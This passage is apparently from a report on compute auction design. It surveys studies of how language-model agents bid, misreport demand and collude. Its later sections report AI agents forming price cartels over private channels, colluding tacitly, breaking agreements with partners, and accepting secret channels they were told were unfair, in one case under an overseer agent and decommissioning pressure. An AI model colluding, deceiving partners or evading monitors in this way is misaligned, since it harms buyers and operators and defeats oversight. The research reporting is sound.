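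Mo and colleagues call the equal-speed rule strategyproof, but they consider only users who overstate how much a fast GPU helps them. User 2 gains 20% by understating its speedup, because the operator then thinks user 2 needs more of the fast GPU to keep up. In Mo and colleagues' test on 24 GPUs, a user who overstated its speedup got less, and the cluster's total speed fell by about 10%. They don't report a test in which a user understated its speedup.

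### Giving up GPUs now to get more later

When a scheduler considers how much each team has already received, a team may gain by asking for less than it needs. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) studies a simple rule of this kind. In each period, the operator gives GPUs first to the teams that have received the least so far, up to the amount they say they can use.

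Suppose a cluster has eight GPUs. Team J can use all of them on each of three days, team K on the first and third days, and team L on the second.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | J's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J is truthful | J 4, K 4 | J 2, L 6 | J 3, K 5 | 9 |
| J asks for nothing on day 1 | J 0, K 8 | J 4, L 4 | J 6, K 2 | 10 |

Because J stays away on the first day, it looks deprived on the second and takes two GPUs from L. By the third day, K has already received eight GPUs, so J gets most of what is available. J and K each end up with one more GPU-day than if J had been truthful, and L ends up with two fewer.

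Fikioris and colleagues prove that a team can't gain under this rule by asking for more than it can use, and that no false report can raise its total by more than 50%, though gains of about 41% are possible. The trick only works if J knows the others' future needs. If it guesses wrong, it gives up four GPUs and gets nothing in return. Themis uses a different rule, so these limits don't apply to it directly, but it also gives priority to jobs that have fared badly so far.

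### What the operator can measure

Calculating a job's ratio requires knowing how fast each training step runs, how much the job slows down when its GPUs are in different places, and how many steps are left. Themis can measure the first two. A program reads the step times from the job's log files. For the slowdown, the 2020 paper suggests starting with rough guesses, such as 10% when GPUs are in different machines and 30% when they are in different racks, and replacing them with measured times as the job runs. Precise numbers aren't essential. In Mahajan and colleagues' simulations, random errors of up to 20% changed the worst ratio by only about 11%.

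The amount of work left is harder to check, and a team can get more offers for its job by understating it. Suppose a job has waited two hours. If it would take four hours on its private share, the wait adds 0.5 to its ratio. If the team claims that it would take one hour, the wait adds 2, and the scheduler is much more likely to invite it to bid. In the first step of an auction, Themis calculates the ratio from the table that the job submitted last time, so a team can't give two different answers, though it can still repeat a false one.

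Many honest estimates also change. In the Microsoft records, about 90% of jobs tested many settings at once, and such jobs often stop testing the unpromising ones early. A scheduler therefore can't treat every revision as a lie, whether a person or a language-model agent wrote the estimate. But it could keep the original estimate of the total work in the ratio, or stop giving priority to a job that has used up its requested steps.

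Measurements can be manipulated too. OEF times a few training steps on each type of GPU, but the user chooses which task to time. User 2 in the example could submit a task that barely benefits from the fast GPU, then run its real jobs. Measuring the real jobs as they run would expose this. A team could still slow its jobs down on purpose, but it would lose training time while it did so.

The operator cannot measure what a result is worth, and Themis gives equal priority to jobs of the same length that have waited equally long. A team with a limited budget of credits at least has to decide which of its own jobs matters more.

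## How language models bid on their own

A strategyproof rule makes honest bidding the best policy, but language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions such as bids) don't always bid honestly. This matters because AI agents would write bids for GPU time in OneChronos's planned market.

No published experiment seems to have had language models bid for machine time. The proportional-share test by Yao and colleagues comes closest, but its agents divided an abstract resource. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) let users bid for faster answers from a busy language model, while an automatic bidder spreads each user's budget over time. They report that the auction raises total welfare without slowing the service, but this result doesn't show how language models bid. Most of the evidence on that comes from auctions of imaginary prizes, a simulated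 job market and an office flea market.

### Models and people in the same auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare how language models and people bid in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, which they revised in September 2026. They ran more than 1,000 auctions with five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-5 mini (August 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) and Meta's small Llama-3-8B. Only GPT-5 mini reasons at length before answering. Usually three copies of one model bid against one another, with instructions to maximise expected profit.

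The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The theoretical bid is the bidder's value in second-price and clock auctions, and two thirds of that value in a pay-as-bid auction with three bidders. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published averages.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Llama-3-8B |
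|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock with visible exits, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Clock with hidden exits, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
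| Pay-as-bid, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

A dash means there were eight or fewer usable bids. The last two rows use a measure based on profit, so they can be compared only with each other.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash had trouble with roughly the same auctions as people. All three bid closer to theory in second-price auctions than in pay-as-bid auctions, and closer in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions wherever there was enough data. If we rank the first five auctions in the table by difficulty, the rankings for GPT-4o and people match on 8 of the 10 pairs. Llama-3-8B reversed the human order in the sealed-bid auctions, and GPT-5 mini made too few errors outside the common-value auctions for its ranking to mean much.

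The models often erred in the opposite direction from people, though. People in second-price auctions tend to bid above their values, as did Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid below theirs. An operator could use such models to guess which of two auctions people will find harder, but not to predict prices.

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but bidders can only roughly estimate its value. Suppose a new cluster is worth 10 credits to each of three teams, who use their own tests to estimate its value at 8, 10 and 12. If each team bids 90% of its estimate, the team with the highest estimate wins with a bid of 10.8 and loses 0.8 credits. Economists call this the winner's curse. All five models, like people, did worse in the pay-as-bid version, and even GPT-5 mini made large errors.

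Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4o agents bid in a simulated eBay market, where they could raise their maximum bids over several periods. The winner made its final bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Roth and Ockenfels found that people also bid late more often on eBay, where deadlines were fixed, than on Amazon, where late bids extended the auction. GPT-4o's training text probably included discussions of last-minute bidding on eBay, so the agents may have been repeating familiar advice instead of working out the advantage of waiting.

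In most of these experiments, agents started each auction without seeing the results of earlier ones. Shah and colleagues did show agents the results of earlier sealed-bid auctions but found no meaningful learning, whereas Sutherland's users at Harvard reportedly did learn.

### Clocks and better explanations

In *Engineering Simplicity* (30 September 2026), three of the same researchers, Zhu, Shah and Parkes, then looked for ways to help models bid honestly. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025, because these models still made enough mistakes to study.

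Three bidders competed for a prize, each with a value drawn from the whole dollars between 0 and 49. In one version, they submitted sealed bids under the second-price rule. In another, the price rose on a clock in steps of 50 cents, and at each step an agent chose whether to stay, without learning whether others had left. A third version kept the sealed bids but added a "payoff tree" to the prompt, which showed that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, that the others pay nothing, and that an agent's bid affects only whether it wins.

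| Average bid minus value | Sealed bid | Sealed bid with payoff tree | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.49 | no improvement | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.63 | −$0.53 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.28 | −$0.86 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.27 | −$2.34 | −$0.3 |

The clock helped every model, as Li's theory of obvious strategyproofness predicts for people. Gemini did even better with the payoff tree, which is easier to add to an existing auction than a clock.

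In these averages, bids above value cancel out bids below it. The next table shows the size of the error regardless of direction, averaged over the four models, for a wider range of additions to the sealed-bid prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A short note that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
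| A statement that all bidders are rational and know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| New wording that calls the highest rival bid the "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| A request to predict what the others will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The changes in the fourth and fifth rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The gains from the payoff tree and the short note are statistically significant before correcting for the twenty prompts Zhu and colleagues tried, but narrowly miss the usual threshold afterward.

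Asking agents to think about rivals made them bid worse because rivals don't affect the best bid in this auction. The harm from the risk-averse instruction is more worrying for an operator, because a team leader might well tell an agent to be careful with credits, and the operator can write the rules but not each team's prompt.

Zhu and colleagues report how far bids were from the bidders' values, not the share of bids that were truthful. Shah and colleagues report that share for a related test. They kept the sealed second-price auction but described each bid as the price at which the bidder would automatically drop out as a clock price rose.

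| Bids within 2% of value | Ordinary description | Clock description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 37% |

Shah and colleagues count Claude as a success because its average error fell slightly, and they attribute Gemini's result to having little room to improve. That could explain a lack of progress, but it doesn't explain a fall from 62% to 37%. Only GPT-4o clearly benefited, so describing an auction as a clock auction is a much less reliable fix than actually running a clock auction.

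### Good plans for the wrong auction

Each agent in these experiments also wrote a short plan before it acted, and Zhu and colleagues compared the plans with the bids. In the sealed second-price auction, the most common plan was one suited to a pay-as-bid auction. For example, a GPT-4o agent with a value of $34 wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. With the ordinary prompt, Claude stated an intention to bid exactly its value in 8% of its plans, Gemini in 3%, GPT-4o in 2% and Gemma in none.

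GPT-4o hardly adjusted to the payment rule. Across all prompts, it bid an average of 82% of its value when winners paid their own bids, and 88% when they paid either the second- or third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids under these rules are 67%, 100% and 200% of the value.

When a plan named an amount, the agent usually bid that amount or within a few cents of it. But the plans didn't show whether an explanation had improved the bids. The short note improved the bids of all four models, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Asking agents to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, without detectably improving the bids. Zhu and colleagues searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases, but a language-model judge with a broader definition also found an explanation of why honest bidding is safe in only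 2.7% of plans. An operator who wants to know whether agents can use an auction should therefore test their bids instead of reading their plans.

A team may not notice these errors in its own results. Suppose an agent values the prize at $40, and its two rivals bid honestly and have values spread evenly between $0 and $49. An honest bid gains the agent about $8.89 on average. Bidding $5.27 less, as Gemma did on average, reduces that gain by only about 42 cents. But the lower bid also reduces the price other winners pay, and sometimes the prize goes to a bidder who values it less.

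Another option is to take the bidding away from the language model. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a design in which a language model only rates how relevant each agent is to a task, and a small separate network helps set the agent's bid. In pay-as-bid auctions, the network learns from wins and losses how far below the agent's value to bid. In second-price auctions, the system enforces truthful bids. An operator could do the same for compute, but would still need an honest and accurate estimate of what a block of compute is worth to the team.

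### Newer models and a new mistake

Most of these findings about sealed second-price auctions do not hold for more recent models. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the ordinary description, these models' bids differed from their values by only 3 cents on average, which left almost no error for the payoff tree to correct.

Some models bid less accurately, though, under the "price to win" wording, which described the same auction without the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by an average of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Many of Sonnet 5's plans derived the equilibrium bid for a pay-as-bid auction, which is two thirds of the value. Bidding that amount misses the value by a third, or about $8.17 on average, which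 explains nearly all of Sonnet 5's error.

Clock auctions can also cause problems for models that no longer need them. In Shah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini stated the right strategy at the start but failed to complete the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no usable bids. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out at prices that were an average of 49 cents from its value. The 50-cent price steps could explain that gap, but it grew to $2.12 when the prompt described related values. An operator should test the exact text of its rules with each model that teams use, and again when teams change models.

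Neither study includes the strongest models of autumn 2026. The results for newer models come mostly from auctions in which honest bidding is the best strategy. GPT-5 mini's errors in common-value auctions suggest that other auctions may still be difficult for these models.

### Bidding for work in Diagon

Pay-as-bid auctions don't offer agents such a simple strategy, but *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) argues that they may still suit AI agents. An agent doesn't have to trust the platform about the second-highest bid, and if it bids less than winning is worth to it, it can expect not to lose money, whatever the others do.

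To make a good profit, an agent has to estimate its chance of winning with each bid. The prompt in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gives a small model a list of bids to choose from, with these estimates included, but in a real market someone has to produce them.

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, April 2026) describes Diagon, a simulated market in which agents had to judge the competition themselves. It had 25 agents, five each based on DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In every round, each agent posted two tasks, such as coding or searching data, and the others could submit sealed offers to do them. The poster chose an offer based on its price, the bidder's reputation and the proposed approach. After seeing the work, the poster could pay the full price or reduce it by up to half.

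Bidders in Diagon sell work, so shading means asking for more than the work costs them. The median bid was about $2.50 for DeepSeek agents and $4 to $5 for those based on Claude and GPT. We can't tell from this which model shaded more, because Liu and colleagues don't compare bids with the bidders' own costs. Claude also cost about 13 times as much as DeepSeek to run for the same amount of text. Part of any markup would also have covered the risk of underpayment. Liu and colleagues' payment records imply that posters paid an average of 81% of the agreed price, so an agent with costs of $2 had to ask for about $2.48 to break even.

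There isn't much evidence that the agents learned to trade better. They kept notes from round to round and built regular partnerships, but posters paid less than 95% of the agreed price in about 42% of deals, and this rate didn't fall over 24 rounds. Posters also underpaid for 14% of the work that was objectively adequate. Liu and colleagues don't report whether bids became more profitable over time.

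The paper's main result is that agents in the market ended up with 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did their own tasks. The way the paper counts rewards probably explains much of this difference. According to its formulas, an agent that posted a task collected the full reward even if the work failed, while an agent working alone received only a fraction of the reward equal to its score, which averaged 46%. Before costs, this rule alone would make rewards in the market about twice as large.

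Liu and colleagues also tried revealing which model each agent used, and the share of deals between different model families fell from 86% to 67%, although they ran this version only once. A compute auction with a fixed clearing rule gives agents less opportunity to favour their own model family, because no agent chooses the winner.

### Teams with stronger and weaker models

Some teams that bid for compute through agents may have better agents than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the effect of such a difference in an office market where agents haggled freely instead of bidding in an auction. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated without human help. In the version of the market where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

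Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In these mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than a tenth of that. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

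Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. This comparison probably overstates the gap between the models, because the two groups of deals involved different items.

People hardly noticed the gap between the two models. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and the gap may be different for newer models.

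A strategyproof auction should make skill matter less than it does in haggling, because a team's best strategy is to bid its true value whatever the others bid. But this protects a team with a weaker model only if the model bids that value. Suppose Gemma 3 27B represents a team that values a block at $27, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents one that values it at $24. If each model makes its average error from the sealed second-price auction, Gemma bids $21.73 and Claude bids $23.51, so the block goes to the team that values it less.

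In a pay-as-bid auction, a more sophisticated model may be at a disadvantage. With three bidders, GPT-5 mini bids almost exactly two thirds of its value, which is the best strategy if its rivals do the same. In another set of Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid about 98% of its value. If GPT-5 mini's team values a block at 10 credits and Claude's team values it at 7, GPT-5 mini bids 6.67 and loses to a bid of 6.86. GPT-5 mini might adjust if it knew its rivals, but Shah and colleagues only tested copies of the same model against one another, so their results don't show whether it would.

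An operator can make poor bidding easier to notice by publishing all the bids after a sealed auction clears. Gemma's team could then see that an honest bid of $27 would have won the block at $23.51, for a gain of $3.49. The people in Project Deal had no comparable way to check, because nobody can know for certain what price a better negotiator would have reached.

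## Collusion among language-model bidders

Even under strategyproof rules, bidders can gain by forming a ring whose members hold down their bids against one another. Economists call this collusion explicit when the members talk to each other, and tacit when each holds back only because it expects the others to do the same.

### What buyers gain by holding back together

In the earlier example, A values its blocks at 10, 7 and 4 credits, B at 8 and 5, and C at 6 and 2. If all three bid honestly for the four blocks, everyone pays B's losing bid of 5 credits per block. If they instead bid only for the blocks they would have won anyway, two for A and one each for B and C, there is no losing bid, and the uniform price falls to the reserve price, or to zero if the operator hasn't set one.

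| | All honest | All three hold back | Only A and B hold back | A and B shut out C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks to A, B, C | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Price per block | 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| A gains | 7 | 17 | 13 | 5 |
| B gains | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| C gains | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total value | 31 | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Revenue | 20 | 0 | 8 | 24 |

When all three hold back, the allocation is still efficient, and an operator paid in credits may not miss the revenue. But the operator loses information about demand. The price of 5 meant that a fifth block would have been worth 5 credits to somebody. If the price is zero, the operator may conclude that nobody wanted a fifth block and buy too few machines next year.

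No team can gain by breaking this agreement. If B bids 5 for a second block, the bid loses and raises the price of B's first block from 0 to 5. To win the second block, B would have to outbid C's 6, and it would pay 12 credits for two blocks worth 13. The teams don't need to communicate if each can guess its share from past auctions.

A and B can also use a ring to drive C out. If B bids 6.50 for a second block, C gets nothing, and a block worth 6 to C goes to B, which values it at 5. A and B together gain 6 credits that week, 13 less than if they had held back. But if C then stops bidding, they can take two blocks each for nothing and gain 30 a week instead of 19. After two weeks without C, they have more than made up the 13 credits.

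### Why some rings hold and others don't

Suppose there is only one block, which A values at 10, B at 8 and C at 6, and the ring decides that A should have it. Under the second-price rule, A bids 10, the others stay out and A pays nothing. B can't profit by cheating, because it would have to pay 10 for a block it values at 8. In a pay-as-bid auction, A has to bid low to pay little. If A bids 1, B can bid 1.01 and gain almost 7.

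A pay-as-bid ring therefore needs a threat to deter its members from cheating. Suppose the three teams take turns winning the block with a bid of 1, so B gains 7 credits every third week. If B also takes A's turn, it gains another 7 once. But if the ring then breaks up, A will outbid B every week and B will gain nothing more. B does better to wait its turn if it expects to need blocks for many more weeks. Taking turns also wastes value, because the block is worth 10 to A but only 8 on average to the team whose turn it is.

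The threat works only if the members know who cheated. If a public board shows bidders' names, A sees at once who outbid it, whereas in a sealed auction the operator may tell A only that it lost.

The theory is less one-sided when auctions are repeated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) explain that taking turns winning is easier to sustain under the second-price rule when bidders learn only who won. If bidders can see all bids and every ring member bids the same low amount, the ring is slightly more stable under the pay-as-bid rule, because a cheater must pay its own higher bid.

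### Simple learning algorithms

Banchio and Skrzypacz then tested simple software in such auctions. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the payoff of each possible bid, usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. Two programs competed for an item worth 1 to each, in 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. The programs ended up bidding competitively under the second-price rule, but their bids averaged 0.24 under pay-as-bid.

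This is the opposite of what the single-block example would suggest. Suppose both programs bid 0.20 and one tries 0.40. In a pay-as-bid auction, it gradually learns that 0.25 wins just as often and costs less, so it lowers its bid and both programs end up bidding low again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so the program has no reason to lower its bid.

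The programs bid competitively in pay-as-bid auctions too once they were told, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Google has given advertisers this information since 2019. With this information, a losing program can work out that every lower bid would also have lost, so it stops returning to those bids.

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that these results come from specific versions of Q-learning with identical bidders. Those bidders also need a lot of practice. A million rounds would take 114 years in an auction that clears every hour, but less than two in one that clears every minute, as Google's current chip market does. Language models can instead start with what their training text contains about cartels and price wars.

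### Language models as buyers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the pay-as-bid experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4. Two agents that valued an item equally bid for it 300 times without exchanging messages. Each could see its own last 100 results, including the lowest bid that would have won, and kept notes for later rounds. The experiment used two prompts, which both set the highest long-run profit as the goal and encouraged exploration. One included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other a reminder that higher bids win more often.

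Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the first prompt and 0.6% with the second. The price and the two agents' profits add up to the item's value, so winners paid about 77% of that value with the first prompt and 99% with the second. One sentence in each team's prompt could therefore reduce an operator's revenue by more than a fifth.

Telling bidders the lowest winning bid had made Q-learning programs compete, but GPT-4 agents with the first prompt still kept their bids low. The experiment had only 12 runs per prompt and used a model from 2023, but it is the closest of these studies to a compute auction because the agents were buyers and the winner paid its own bid. Yao and colleagues' proportional-share test also used buyers, but its prompt explained how to keep bids low.

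### Agents that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had costs of $80 per lot. In each of 30 rounds, each agent could trade one lot at the midpoint between the matched bid and offer. All the agents in the main test used GPT-4.1. In one version, each seller could send a message to all the other sellers once a round.

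Agrawal and colleagues also tested two kinds of pressure. In one, an overseer agent read the messages and could limit all sellers to five characters per message if it found serious collusion. The sellers also knew that they could lose their trading licences. In the other, a message from the chief executive told each seller that management tracked its average sale price and would decommission it if margins weren't healthy.

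| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is total profit divided by average margin, so it is only approximate. It suggests that the sellers who held out for higher prices lost a lot of sales.

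Sellers tried to coordinate significantly more often when they could send messages, but the price difference is uncertain. With ten sessions in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals for the two average prices overlap. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but supply and demand balance at any price between $80 and $100 in this market, so an average of $90.52 isn't much evidence of collusion by itself.

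The effect of pressure is much larger, but the prompt alone may produce it, without any collusion. An agent that management will judge by its average price has a reason to refuse low-priced sales whatever the other sellers do. Teams buying compute could easily make the same mistake of judging an agent by its average price. An agent that has to report a low average price per node-hour may bid too little and leave its team without machines.

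*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an online forum post, describes a similar market with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Bids and offers were sealed, but agents could see past trades and send private messages through an optional channel. They were told to maximise profit and that someone else was responsible for risk checks. Nothing in the prompt suggested coordinating.

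OpenAI's o3 model then rated the logs for illegal conduct on a scale up to 10. It gave a score of at least 7 to 75% of Grok 4's games, 71% of DeepSeek R1's, 51% of its own, 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 36% of Claude Opus 4's and 23% of GPT-4o's. Some sellers set minimum prices. Others took turns winning. One GPT-4o agent proposed that it win the current round and its partner win the next.

These scores depend on one model's judgment of what agents wrote, and they don't measure how far prices moved. The post calls the market a pay-as-bid auction, but trades cleared at the midpoint between bid and offer, which gave buyers and sellers a reason to coordinate with each other too. When the experimenter blocked messages among sellers and among buyers, some sellers made deals with buyers instead. One Claude Opus 4 agent repeatedly arranged to offer at 40 while a buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52. In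 a compute market where teams also sell quota, as in Google's 2009 auctions, blocking messages between buyers would not prevent deals between buyers and sellers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents acted as sellers. They all had the same wholesale cost, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Cartels usually become harder to hold together as they grow, which makes collusion among eight agents notable, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the agreements lasted.

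### Agreements that agents broke

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs contests in which agents operate competing vending machines for a simulated year. In a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest of the three and reduced its 65-cent margin by only one cent.

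A buyer can do the same in a pay-as-bid auction. If three teams agree to bid at most 3 credits for a block, any of them can win it by bidding 3.01.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Opus 5 still finished behind Sol, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400, while Kimi had about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Vending Times gives Opus 5's balance as $11,182, but that is its average from a separate test in which it ran a business alone.

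Models from the same company behaved differently in these contests. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. An operator can't assume that a newer model will be less likely to collude, and a few contests can't show how often any of these models would collude in an auction.

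### Coordinating through prices alone

In another version of its pricing game, Anthropic removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public listings board, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, and it may be, but sellers of identical goods also end up with equal prices when they compete hard. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

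In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran their main pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using two sellers that couldn't exchange messages. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79. It would have been 1.47 if each seller had maximised its immediate profit, and 1.92 if they had shared a monopoly. The original experiment with GPT-4 gives some idea why the price was so high. Many of the agents' plans mentioned avoiding a price war, and prices fell when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting into the plans.

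Lee (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026) asked whether this kind of tacit collusion survives when sellers use different models. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods. Lee used each AI company's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The sellers couldn't communicate, but each saw all four prices from the last 20 periods. Lee's collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

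In single-model markets, the index averaged 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek's Flash model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. In most runs, the GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, so the negative index doesn't mean that they competed. The table compares mixed markets with the average for the same models in single-model markets.

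| Sellers | Index in the mixed market | Average of the unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Taken together, the mixed markets weren't significantly less collusive than the unmixed ones. Lee emphasises that the market with all four models was significantly less collusive, but this result doesn't pass the usual significance threshold after correcting for the seven mixes tested. The choice of models appears to matter more than variety. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, so a market with either of them started well above the monopoly price of 2.05.

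Keeping prices high wasn't the most profitable strategy in mixed markets. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, because the others priced slightly below Gemini and took some of its customers. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts, so collusion in these markets seems to have depended more on inertia than on punishing undercutting. Similarly, a team whose agent asked for less compute to keep the price down could end up helping rivals that asked for more.

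Results from other experiments are also mixed. Agrawal and colleagues found an average price of $89.37 when some sellers were GPT-4.1 and others Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 alone and $88.63 for Claude alone. They conclude that mixing models can help buyers, but the mixed group made the highest total profit, and the confidence intervals overlap. Lee cites an earlier study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of different models divided markets about as much as pairs of the same model.

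Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, in research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software predates language-model agents, but the finding suggests that tacit collusion isn't confined to simulations.

How a company sets up its agents can matter as much as which model it picks. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes the whole market. Agents that chose a new price every period from a detailed history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Other agents worked from summaries of their own profits and chose a mix of prices to use over the next 25 or 50 periods. When these agents played against copies of themselves, prices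 moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of this large difference was due to the summaries.

### Offers of a secret channel

Most of these experiments built the means of communication into the market. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) instead tested whether agents would accept a secret tool they had been told was unfair. It used two four-player games: Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and Cleanup, in which players pick apples and must keep a river clean so that more apples grow. An agent could accept or refuse a secret channel to one other player, or a secret strategic hint for the pair. The chosen partner also had to agree.

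Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that they were unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the channel neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one.

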